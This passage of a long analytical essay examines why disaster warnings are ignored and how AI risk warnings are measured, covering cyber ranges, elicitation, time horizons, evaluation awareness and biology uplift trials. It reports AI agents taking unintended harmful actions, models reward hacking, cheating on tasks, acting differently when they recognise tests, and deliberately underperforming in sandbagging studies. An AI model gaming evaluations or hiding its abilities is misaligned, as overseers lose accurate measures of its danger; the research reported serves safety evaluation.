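Betts also argued that the usual remedies create problems of their own. He cites two crises that involved opposite mistakes, and a rule that corrects either mistake makes the other more likely. A Senate committee criticised American officials for relying on the latest raw reports instead of refined analysis, a habit that contributed to the intelligence failure in the Cyprus crisis of 1974. Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, analysts disregarded raw signs of war because finished assessments had called war unlikely.

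A false alarm can also discredit the person who raised it, as happened before the 1973 war. In May, Israeli commanders thought an attack was more likely than they did in October. When none came, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility in arguments with intelligence officers. In October he was right, but he could not persuade his colleagues. Betts takes this account from another scholar.

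*Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) sums up Betts's position as the paradox that major failures happen even though accurate signals always precede them. The CIA's review of a later Betts book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, reports his advice that policymakers should accept an occasional disaster. That advice is sound, but an organisation that cannot prevent every failure may still be able to halve their number. Betts drew mainly on famous failures, which can't show how far reform might lower the failure rate.

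In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, who coordinated US counterterrorism policy before the 2001 attacks, and R. P. Eddy proposed criteria for judging which warners deserve a hearing. They studied cases in which the authorities ignored people who had correctly predicted disasters, such as the flooding of New Orleans and the collapse of Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. The criteria cover the warning, the decision makers, the critics and the warner. In their view, a credible warner is a proven expert who argues from data, questions the consensus and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm. They also advise examining critics' objections closely, because critics who say only that such a thing has never happened, or that this is not the time to deal with it, have not answered the warner's data.

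Clarke and Eddy then applied the criteria to people whose predictions had not yet been proved right or wrong, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The criteria are reasonable questions to ask, but their ability to identify people whose warnings are sound is unproven, because Clarke and Eddy derived them from people who turned out to be right. Many people who predicted disasters that never came were also experts with data and a strong sense of duty.

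### The flaw in studying only disasters

All these studies start from a disaster and look back for warnings, so they don't show how often a warning is followed by disaster. Suppose 20 projects ended in disaster and 18 of them had a written warning, while 2,000 similar projects ended well and 1,200 of those had one too. Only 1.5% of the 1,218 projects with a warning ended in disaster, compared with 0.25% of those without. In this invented example, projects with a warning are about six times as likely to end in disaster, so a warning is worth investigating, but a manager who cancelled every project with a warning would cancel 1,200 safe ones to prevent 18 disasters.

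Leaving out uneventful cases can also hide a danger, as it did on the night before the *Challenger* launch. The people discussing temperature compared only the flights on which the O-rings had been damaged. Damage had occurred on the coldest flight and on one of the warmest, so temperature did not seem to matter. The presidential commission later added the flights without damage to the comparison. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damage, compared with all four of the colder flights.

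Successful warnings are harder to find than failures. Grabo points out in *Warning Intelligence* that they may go unnoticed even within the government, because officials can rarely prove that a forecast averted a disaster.

Volcanoes are one of the few dangers for which successful warnings are easy to recognize, because evacuation doesn't stop an eruption. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had been quiet for about 500 years when steam explosions began in April 1991. Philippine and American scientists set up instruments, mapped the areas that earlier eruptions had buried, and published a scale of five alert levels. They also set minimum waiting times before anyone could lower the alert, in case the volcano went quiet just before erupting. To convince doubtful officials, they showed a video of what eruptions do to towns. They raised the alert to its highest level on 9 June, and the main eruption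 came on 15 June.

Scientists at the US Geological Survey, which took part in the work, later estimated that the forecasts had saved at least 5,000 lives. Nobody can know exactly how many people would have stayed without the forecasts, but many of the evacuated villages were in the path of the hot flows. The effort still succeeded only narrowly, as Chris Newhall and Raymundo Punongbayan, who led the two scientific teams, indicated in the title of their account, *The Narrow Margin of Successful Volcanic-Risk Mitigation* (1996).

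In 1976, authorities on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe evacuated about 70,000 people from around a volcano for months, but no major eruption followed. In 1985, a mudflow from Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia killed about 23,000 people, although scientists had already published a map showing the danger. Researchers can compare this false alarm and this miss with the successful warning at Pinatubo and ask what distinguished them. At Pinatubo, scientists had agreed in advance what each level of unrest would mean, and officials had tied evacuation zones to those levels.

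### Experiments on near misses

A launch that succeeds despite a damaged O-ring is a near miss, and Vaughan's account implies that people tend to learn the wrong lesson from such events. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and clearly higher than after a failure.

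In a second set of experiments, participants decided whether a Mars rover should keep driving through a dust storm or stop. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive more often than those without that information. The risk felt smaller to them, although they did not seem to have lowered their estimate of the probability of damage.

How people respond to a near miss depends on how it is described to them. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, tested this mainly with hurricanes. People took fewer precautions if they saw the near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more if the description made clear that disaster had almost happened, for instance because a tree had nearly hit the house. The choices were mostly hypothetical, with little at stake, so they are better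 evidence of the bias's direction than of its size in a real organisation.

### Tornado warnings and the cost of false alarms

Tornado warnings provide far better evidence about false alarms than the single anecdote of Elazar's lost credibility. The US National Weather Service issues thousands of these warnings and can soon check whether a tornado came. About three in four are false alarms.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with many and few recent false alarms, adjusting for differences such as tornado strength and population density. When the share of an area's warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. They concluded that forecasters could not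 reduce casualties just by issuing more warnings, because the harm from extra false alarms would roughly cancel the benefit of warning of more tornadoes.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), a later study by JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto, casts doubt on the explanation that people stop listening to warnings after too many false alarms. It surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. Residents' beliefs about the share of false alarms were unrelated to the actual share in their county, and the actual share did not predict whether they said they took shelter. People who believed that false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to act.

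Simmons and Sutter measured deaths, while the other study relied on survey answers. Deaths are more reliable data, but Simmons and Sutter could not observe how anyone responded to a warning, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways they did not measure. A false-alarm effect is plausible, but neither study justifies assuming that every mistaken warning produces it to the same degree.

### Voters and preparation

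Elected leaders also have to consider what voters reward. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county results in US presidential elections with federal spending on disasters. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief after a disaster, but spending on preparation brought no detectable gain. Yet they estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

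These are correlations, and the $15 figure depends on how well the analysis separates the effect of preparation from differences between places. Voters may also have a better reason than short-sightedness for not rewarding prevention. In *Preventing Prevention* (2019), Sean Gailmard and John Patty use a mathematical model to show that sensible voters can withhold credit because they can't tell whether prevention was needed or whether a politician was wasting money. In either case, a government that spends money to act on a warning may get no credit for it.

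### What should carry over to AI

The near-miss experiments are probably the safest to apply to AI, because they included people who worked on a hazardous technology and the mistake they revealed does not depend on the details of spaceflight. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI took harmful actions that their developers had not intended. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, similarly argues that these incidents are easy to dismiss because none had serious consequences. The hurricane study suggests an easy precaution, which is to state in every incident report how close the event came to causing serious harm.

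Normalisation of deviance is harder to recognise in AI. The O-ring engineers had a written standard that the ring should not be damaged, and could see each departure from it. AI developers often can't say in advance what counts as normal behaviour for a new model. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It by writers who expect advanced AI to be catastrophic, argues that warning signs are of little use without a theory of what they mean. Its example is the *Titan*, a submersible built by the company OceanGate. After passengers heard a loud bang in July 2022, sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated it as an emergency, and the next few dives went well. In June 2023 the hull imploded, killing everyone aboard.

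The *Titan* shows the danger of measuring something without deciding which reading would stop the next dive. But people don't always need a mature theory before they can act. The full record of O-ring damage gave a strong reason not to launch in the cold, even without a complete explanation, and the scientists at Pinatubo began moving people without being able to predict the date of the eruption. The engineers and volcanologists did have a history of comparable flights and eruptions, which may be short or missing for an AI system with new abilities.

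AI models also differ from volcanoes and O-rings because some can recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves differently when observed is more like the Japanese carriers, whose radio silence American analysts took as evidence that they were still in home waters.

Of this evidence, the tornado results are the least certain to apply to AI warnings. A resident hears a tornado warning on the radio and decides within minutes whether to take shelter. An AI warning goes to a few executives or officials, who know who raised it and remember whether the last one proved correct. Elazar's experience may therefore be closer to theirs, and one false alarm could do more damage than the tornado figures suggest, though nobody has measured this.

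There are also far too few AI warnings to measure how often they are wrong. If 700 of 1,000 tornado warnings prove false, the long-run rate of false warnings is probably between 67% and 73%. If seven of ten AI warnings prove false, the same calculation gives a range from 35% to 93%. That range also assumes that all ten warnings have a clear outcome, which is unlikely if developers act on them.

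## Capability tests: what they detect and what they miss

In capability evaluations, testers can set many models the same task and count the failures as well as the successes, which avoids one weakness of the disaster record. But the result depends on what they ask a model to do and how much help they give it. A hacking test that AISI published on 1 December 2026 shows how many choices affect a single score.

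### From a task to a score

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test called Zero Energy. It is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model can attack without harming anyone. An earlier range from the institute, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company with weak security. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its builders did not deliberately plant a way in.

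Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test network, which belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The company's corporate, management and research computers have separate login systems. The model starts on a machine connected to the network, but it has no passwords. AISI gives it no hints and one goal, which is to recover a scrambled form of the research administrator's password that would give it control of the research computers. A run succeeds if the model submits the correct value, so the testers have little room to argue about the score.

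Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

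Twelve runs are a small sample. A model that succeeds only 78% of the time still has a 5% chance of 12 successes in a row. Small samples also make failures less reassuring. A model that breaks in on one attempt in ten will fail 12 runs in a row 28% of the time, and the testers will report a score of zero. An attacker who made 20 attempts with that model would get in at least once 88% of the time, and at $168 per attempt would spend about $3,400.

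### Whether the test was too easy

A common objection is that such tests exaggerate the danger, because real targets have defenders and the tasks are artificial. Zero Energy gives this objection some support. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. Automated security software protected the network, but no security team watched it or responded to the attack. AISI also turned off a standard Windows protection for stored passwords, which did not work well in the simulation. A router set-up error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block at the start. AISI plans to correct the error and to test models from starting positions both outside and inside the network.

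A security team would have had about 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run, and a little over five hours to notice its fastest. The test can't show whether that would have been enough time to stop it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, accepted that the result does not prove that a model could evade a capable security team or reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He based this judgement on the security practices that the centre commonly sees, not on a measurement.

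An artificial network can also be harder to attack than a real one. Zero Energy had no real users to make mistakes and none of the old, neglected systems that real companies accumulate. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, found that the model consistently exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but never succeeded against a fully hardened one. This supports the objection for the best-protected organisations, but many organisations are less well protected. OpenAI's agents also broke into a real company, Hugging Face, in July.

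The objection is most convincing as a warning about what the score measures. Zero Energy shows what the models can do on that network under those conditions. The harm criminals could do with the models also depends on safeguards, defenders and how the criminals would first get into a network. The gap between test scores and real harm is even wider for biological weapons, which is one reason researchers run trials with people.

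### Why a score usually understates ability

A model that completes a task fairly can do that task, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough to get the model to succeed. A score is therefore usually a lower bound on what the model can do under the conditions of the test. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI said the same of Zero Energy and added that the models' abilities probably exceed what it had reported.

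Computing time is the easiest form of elicitation to measure. Testers count it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared different token budgets on two cyber ranges, using seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. An attacker could get this improvement without special skill by spending more money.

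A test's token limit can determine its result. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run cost about $50, which suggests it used roughly 22 million. With a limit of 10 million, most or all of the 12 successful runs would probably have failed, and AISI would have reported that the model could not break in.

Better prompts and extra training also raise scores. In *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with only eight hours' use of one high-end AI chip. They let the agent make more attempts and take more steps, refined its instructions, and trained it on its own successes. Its score on a set of beginners' hacking puzzles rose by more than 40% relative to its starting score. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, had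 earlier scored 95% on the same puzzles in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), where previous researchers had reported 29% and 72%. Palisade used better prompts, ordinary hacking tools and several attempts per puzzle. Part of its improvement over the earlier results comes from differences between the models, and the puzzles are far easier than a company network, so neither study shows how much a score on a range like Zero Energy would rise with better elicitation.

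A missing tool affects weaker models most. The two Astra models built or repaired their own tools during the test, but a model that cannot do this may fail a task it could have finished with a program anyone can download.

Testers also face a conflict between finding a model's full ability and comparing it fairly with others. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI treats these as separate claims. A fair comparison requires the same conditions, such as budget, for every model, while finding a model's full ability requires giving it whatever helps it most. A score from a fair comparison can therefore understate what an attacker could do with the model.

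The score also applies to only one version of a model. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts and a newer version in six of ten. That difference could be chance, because two equally good versions that each succeed about half the time would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done.

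### When a score is too high

A model's score stops being a lower bound on its capability if the model cheats. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring and gets credit without doing the work. The startup Gray Swan measured how often models do this in 25 scenarios of its own. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates may be very different on other tests, but a range this wide means that comparing two models' scores requires checking how each model earned them.

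Refusals have the opposite effect, because they hide what a model can do. OpenAI advises evaluators to report how they checked for both problems. On Zero Energy, switching off the safeguards dealt with refusals, and a correct password value is hard to fake. But the router error still gave the models an advantage unrelated to the skill AISI wanted to measure.

### Saturation

If a model fails tasks that are clearly easier than the dangerous ones, it is probably below the capability threshold. Once it passes nearly every task, the test is saturated, and developers can no longer use it to show that the model is below the threshold. A model that can barely do the hardest task and a far more capable one could both get full scores.

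Irregular and AISI both tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and the apparent progress between the two models depends heavily on the test.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Irregular: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| AISI: Zero Energy | 0% | 100% |

*Average success on Irregular's tasks, and share of completed runs that succeeded on Zero Energy.*

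Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that little had changed, because the older model was already so close to the maximum that the score could rise by only six points. On Zero Energy, by contrast, scores jumped from zero for one model to full marks for the next, with no intermediate results to warn that the ability was approaching. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, so testers can see models getting further into the attack before any of them completes it.

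OpenAI ran into saturation with its own tests, reporting that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. A blog post by the technology company noze, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on a harder test called ExploitGym. The new flaws may be more difficult, or the model may have seen some of the old ones in its training data, in which case the 100% exaggerated its skill. The two ExploitBench scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

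The change in what the evidence could support was already visible in August 2026, when OpenAI wrote before GPT-6 Astra's release that its preliminary results were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". This is a weaker claim than saying the model had reached Critical, OpenAI's highest cyber threshold. That threshold covers a model that can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or one that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. A developer's safety framework determines how it should act when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold.

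Harder tests are the obvious remedy, but they take time to build. AISI spent five months on the Zero Energy range and published the result about three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. By then, two models had solved it in every completed run, so it was already saturated for them.

### Time horizons

METR tries to avoid the ceiling of a percentage score by measuring ability in hours. It collects software and research tasks, records how long skilled people need for each, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve to the results. In a simplified form, the chance that the model completes a task is

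p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The hours measure how long the person takes, so a model with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task much faster.

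In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It could not give a more precise figure because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Few of those tasks are that long, so the estimate depends on extending the curve past most of the data, and a handful of results can change it substantially.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks, and its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those runs. The estimate was about 11 hours if they counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Another scoring method gave 71 hours. The choice of scoring method alone changed the estimate by a factor of at least 24, which is as much as models would gain in about a year and a half if horizons doubled every four months.

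Even a reliable time horizon is only a partial guide to how dangerous a model is. Most of METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which favours the model. A 50% success rate is too low for a company that needs dependable work, but it may be enough for an attacker who can try again.

### Warning by trend

A series of test scores might show how models' abilities are changing, even if single scores are unreliable. AISI estimates how long it takes for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete to double. Its estimate was eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and the next models exceeded both trends.

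The revised estimate calls for a larger safety buffer. Ability that doubles every eight months grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year, while ability that doubles every 4.7 months grows by a factor of 5.9. A developer that tests every six months and can add safeguards at once should set its alert level at 59% of the dangerous level if the doubling time is eight months, and at 41% if it is 4.7 months. If the developer assumed eight months but ability doubled every 4.7, a model that scored just below the alert level could be 44% past the dangerous level by the next test.

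AISI's specific forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that progress in 2026 exceeded AISI's expectations even though the institute kept raising them. Before April, no publicly released model had completed "The Last Ones". GPT-6 Astra, released five months later, solved Zero Energy, which is much harder.

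Trends are still useful despite these errors. The direction was right each time, and a defender who prepared for the slower trend was better off than one who expected no growth. But each estimate rests on a few models, and a single strong release can change it. AISI's own study shows that models do better with more tokens, so the doubling time also depends on the testers' budget. A developer setting a buffer should therefore plan for a doubling time shorter than the latest estimate.

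Haigh warned British organisations that he expects models anyone can download to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. He based this on a different kind of trend, AISI's estimate that such models trail the leading ones by four to six months. The forecast gives defenders a rough date to prepare for, as long as the gap stays about the same.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test much as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens that assumption. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the share of test runs in which an experimental model's written reasoning showed this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. OpenAI later found that this kind of reasoning had also increased in its o3 model and newer ones during training meant to make them more capable.

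The problem has grown since. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) acknowledges that more capable models are better at spotting artificial tests, so results may overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI added that a test that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

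Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six OpenAI models all behaved worse in a test of whether an agent respects warnings than in similar situations from real programming work. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models did worse in the test even though their written reasoning mentioned a test more often there (in 57.0% to 83.7% of runs, depending on the model) than in the real cases (4.6% to 23.5%).

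The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the gap. They respected the warnings in 61.3% of the runs in which they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then found in an experiment that telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose moved its results strongly in opposite directions. This experiment is better evidence of cause than the comparison between test cases and real ones, which matched only roughly. Six models from one developer are also too few to show that tests generally make models look worse than they are.

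A capability evaluation can miss what a model is able to do, because a model that recognises the test might deliberately underperform. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, points out that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all rely on such evaluations. Apollo Research showed in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024) that models can underperform in this way. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, a goal that depended on its skill at mathematics, and let it read that a high score would lead the developer to remove that skill. Its accuracy on simple arithmetic fell from 99% to 34%. The researchers had designed the situation to give the model a reason to score low, so the result is little evidence of how common such underperformance is.

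Testers may not be able to tell when a model is hiding its abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at AISI and other organisations had one team train models, some of which hid their abilities, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Changing the prompts did not reliably reveal the hidden abilities, but further training did, even with a single correct example of the task. The same training sometimes also improved the honest models, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been holding back. A developer that only wants to know how dangerous its model could become can use the higher score without settling that question.

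## Trials with people, and the argument that warnings are overstated

A developer that knows exactly what a model can do may still not know how much the model would help a person. The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory work. In 2025 the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it, even within their own specialities, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). But experts wrote those questions, so each one already describes the problem in technical terms. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice the problem, describe it, tell a good answer from a bad one, and carry out the good one by hand. The beginner might also have found the same advice with a search engine.

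Ho and Berg (2025) addressed this problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, a step the company called "precautionary and provisional". The most direct way to test whether an AI model helps people complete a task is a randomised uplift trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give only one group the model, and compare how many people in each group succeed. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so if the results differ by more than chance would explain, the model is the likely cause. Both groups can use the internet, so that the trial measures what the model adds to it.

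### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

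Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that imitate the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and they could try each one as often as they liked. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure, which Hong and colleagues chose in advance, was how many people completed three of the tasks, which they called the core sequence. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it.

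The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was significant among all 153 participants. The closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. But leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups less alike, and one significant result among several comparisons may be due to chance. Other results also suggested a small benefit. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and it had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

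The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for another task, and a novice may not be able to spot such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI lost some confidence in its usefulness, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

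### What the numbers rule out

Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 out of 100 novices can complete such a task with the internet alone, the estimate implies that about 28 would with AI, with an interval from about 15 to 52.

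The interval makes it unlikely that these models tripled novices' success on a typical task, but it is compatible with their having reduced success by a quarter, made no difference, or more than doubled it. The lack of a significant difference in the trial therefore doesn't mean that AI had no effect. The statistical model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helped, but this is weaker evidence than a planned comparison. Hong and colleagues added the analysis because completion rates were low, and it generalises from only five tasks.

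In the same analysis, the estimated improvement for the whole core sequence is only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying an improvement of 1.42 across three tasks would give nearly 2.9. One possible reason for the difference is that people who complete one task tend to complete the next, with or without AI.

The planned comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. Only 6.6% of the internet group did, so the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. For an 80% chance, they would have needed more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as they had.

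The completion rates also don't show how many novices could make a weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask participants to join the tasks into one continuous project.

### Trials of written work

Models of the same generation looked far more helpful when people worked only on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for some of them. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The lower end of this interval is almost the same as the upper end of the laboratory trial's interval, but the two trials measured different kinds of success.

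Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Only ten people answered all the multiple-choice and short written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, so much of the result depends on very few participants.

Anthropic has tested planning, which is closer to what an attacker would do than answering questions. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher, and their plans had far fewer critical failures. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that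 the groups had eight to ten people and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial by six other developers.

In groups that small, one or two unusually able people can change the average considerably. Anthropic also acknowledges that writing a plan is an imperfect substitute for carrying it out, which requires materials, practical skill and persistence.

Anthropic has run written trials with people who have doctorates in biology. In its virology trial for Claude Opus 4.5, the group with the model did 1.97 times as well as the group with only the internet. In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, with 33 participants, average scores were 0.64 with a model and 0.37 without. Even the best plans were not fully viable.

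### The case that warnings are overstated

Sceptics can point to the laboratory trial. Its models were considered alarming because they outscored most experts on virology questions and greatly improved novices' written work, but they made no detectable difference to how many people finished the core laboratory tasks.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor had given a reason to expect this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but they argue that this shows very little about whether it can practise law. The exam rewards recalling and applying information, which language models do well. In their view, the easier a task is to measure with a standard test, the less likely it is to resemble professional work. They say the only sure way to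 measure an application's usefulness is to test it with professionals in realistic conditions, and that such studies usually find modest benefits. Their main examples were law and software, but the laboratory trial fits the pattern.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the risk of biological weapons is real but deny that it is specific to AI, because information about such weapons is already online. They would rather restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment and screen orders for biological supplies, which also protects against attackers who don't use AI. On this view, a warning about a model is mainly a reason to strengthen those defences, not to withhold the model.

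In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes related objections to METR's time horizons. He argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that the tasks cover only software, and that people wrongly assume the curve will keep rising. He compares this assumption to expecting a baby that doubles its weight in four months to keep doubling it until college.

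Marcus was writing about software, but his point about reliability is stronger in biology. A hacker can repeat a failed attack for a few hundred dollars, whereas a failed laboratory procedure can waste days of work. The participants in Cambridge could try as many times as they liked for eight weeks, and 94% still did not complete the core sequence. His warning about extending trends has held up less well, because models' hacking ability has since grown faster than AISI forecast, as the Zero Energy results showed.

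Some earlier warnings also look excessive now. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone can now download far more capable models.

That outcome does not prove the delay was a mistake, because OpenAI could not have known it in advance and waiting nine months had little downside. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, wrote later in 2019 that the decision had started a much-needed discussion about when to restrict AI research, whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold. A better criticism is that the delay may have achieved little, because others, including an undergraduate, were soon reproducing the model.

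Developers may also have a motive to exaggerate, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat model announcements and accompanying documents as advertising for customers and investors. This possible motive is a good reason to want outside evidence, but it does not show that a particular warning is false. In biology, Anthropic has published evidence that weakens its own case. It reported a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people that found no sign of uplift, and it co-sponsored the larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

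The tornado studies left it unclear how much false alarms damage trust, but a false alarm that leads to restrictions on models does more direct harm. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that such restrictions deprive the public of useful tools to stop a few criminals. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software, fearing that it would help criminals. Courts and officials later rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became essential to online banking. Money and attention spent on restricting models may also leave less for protecting hospitals or screening orders, which would help against any attacker.

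### The reply

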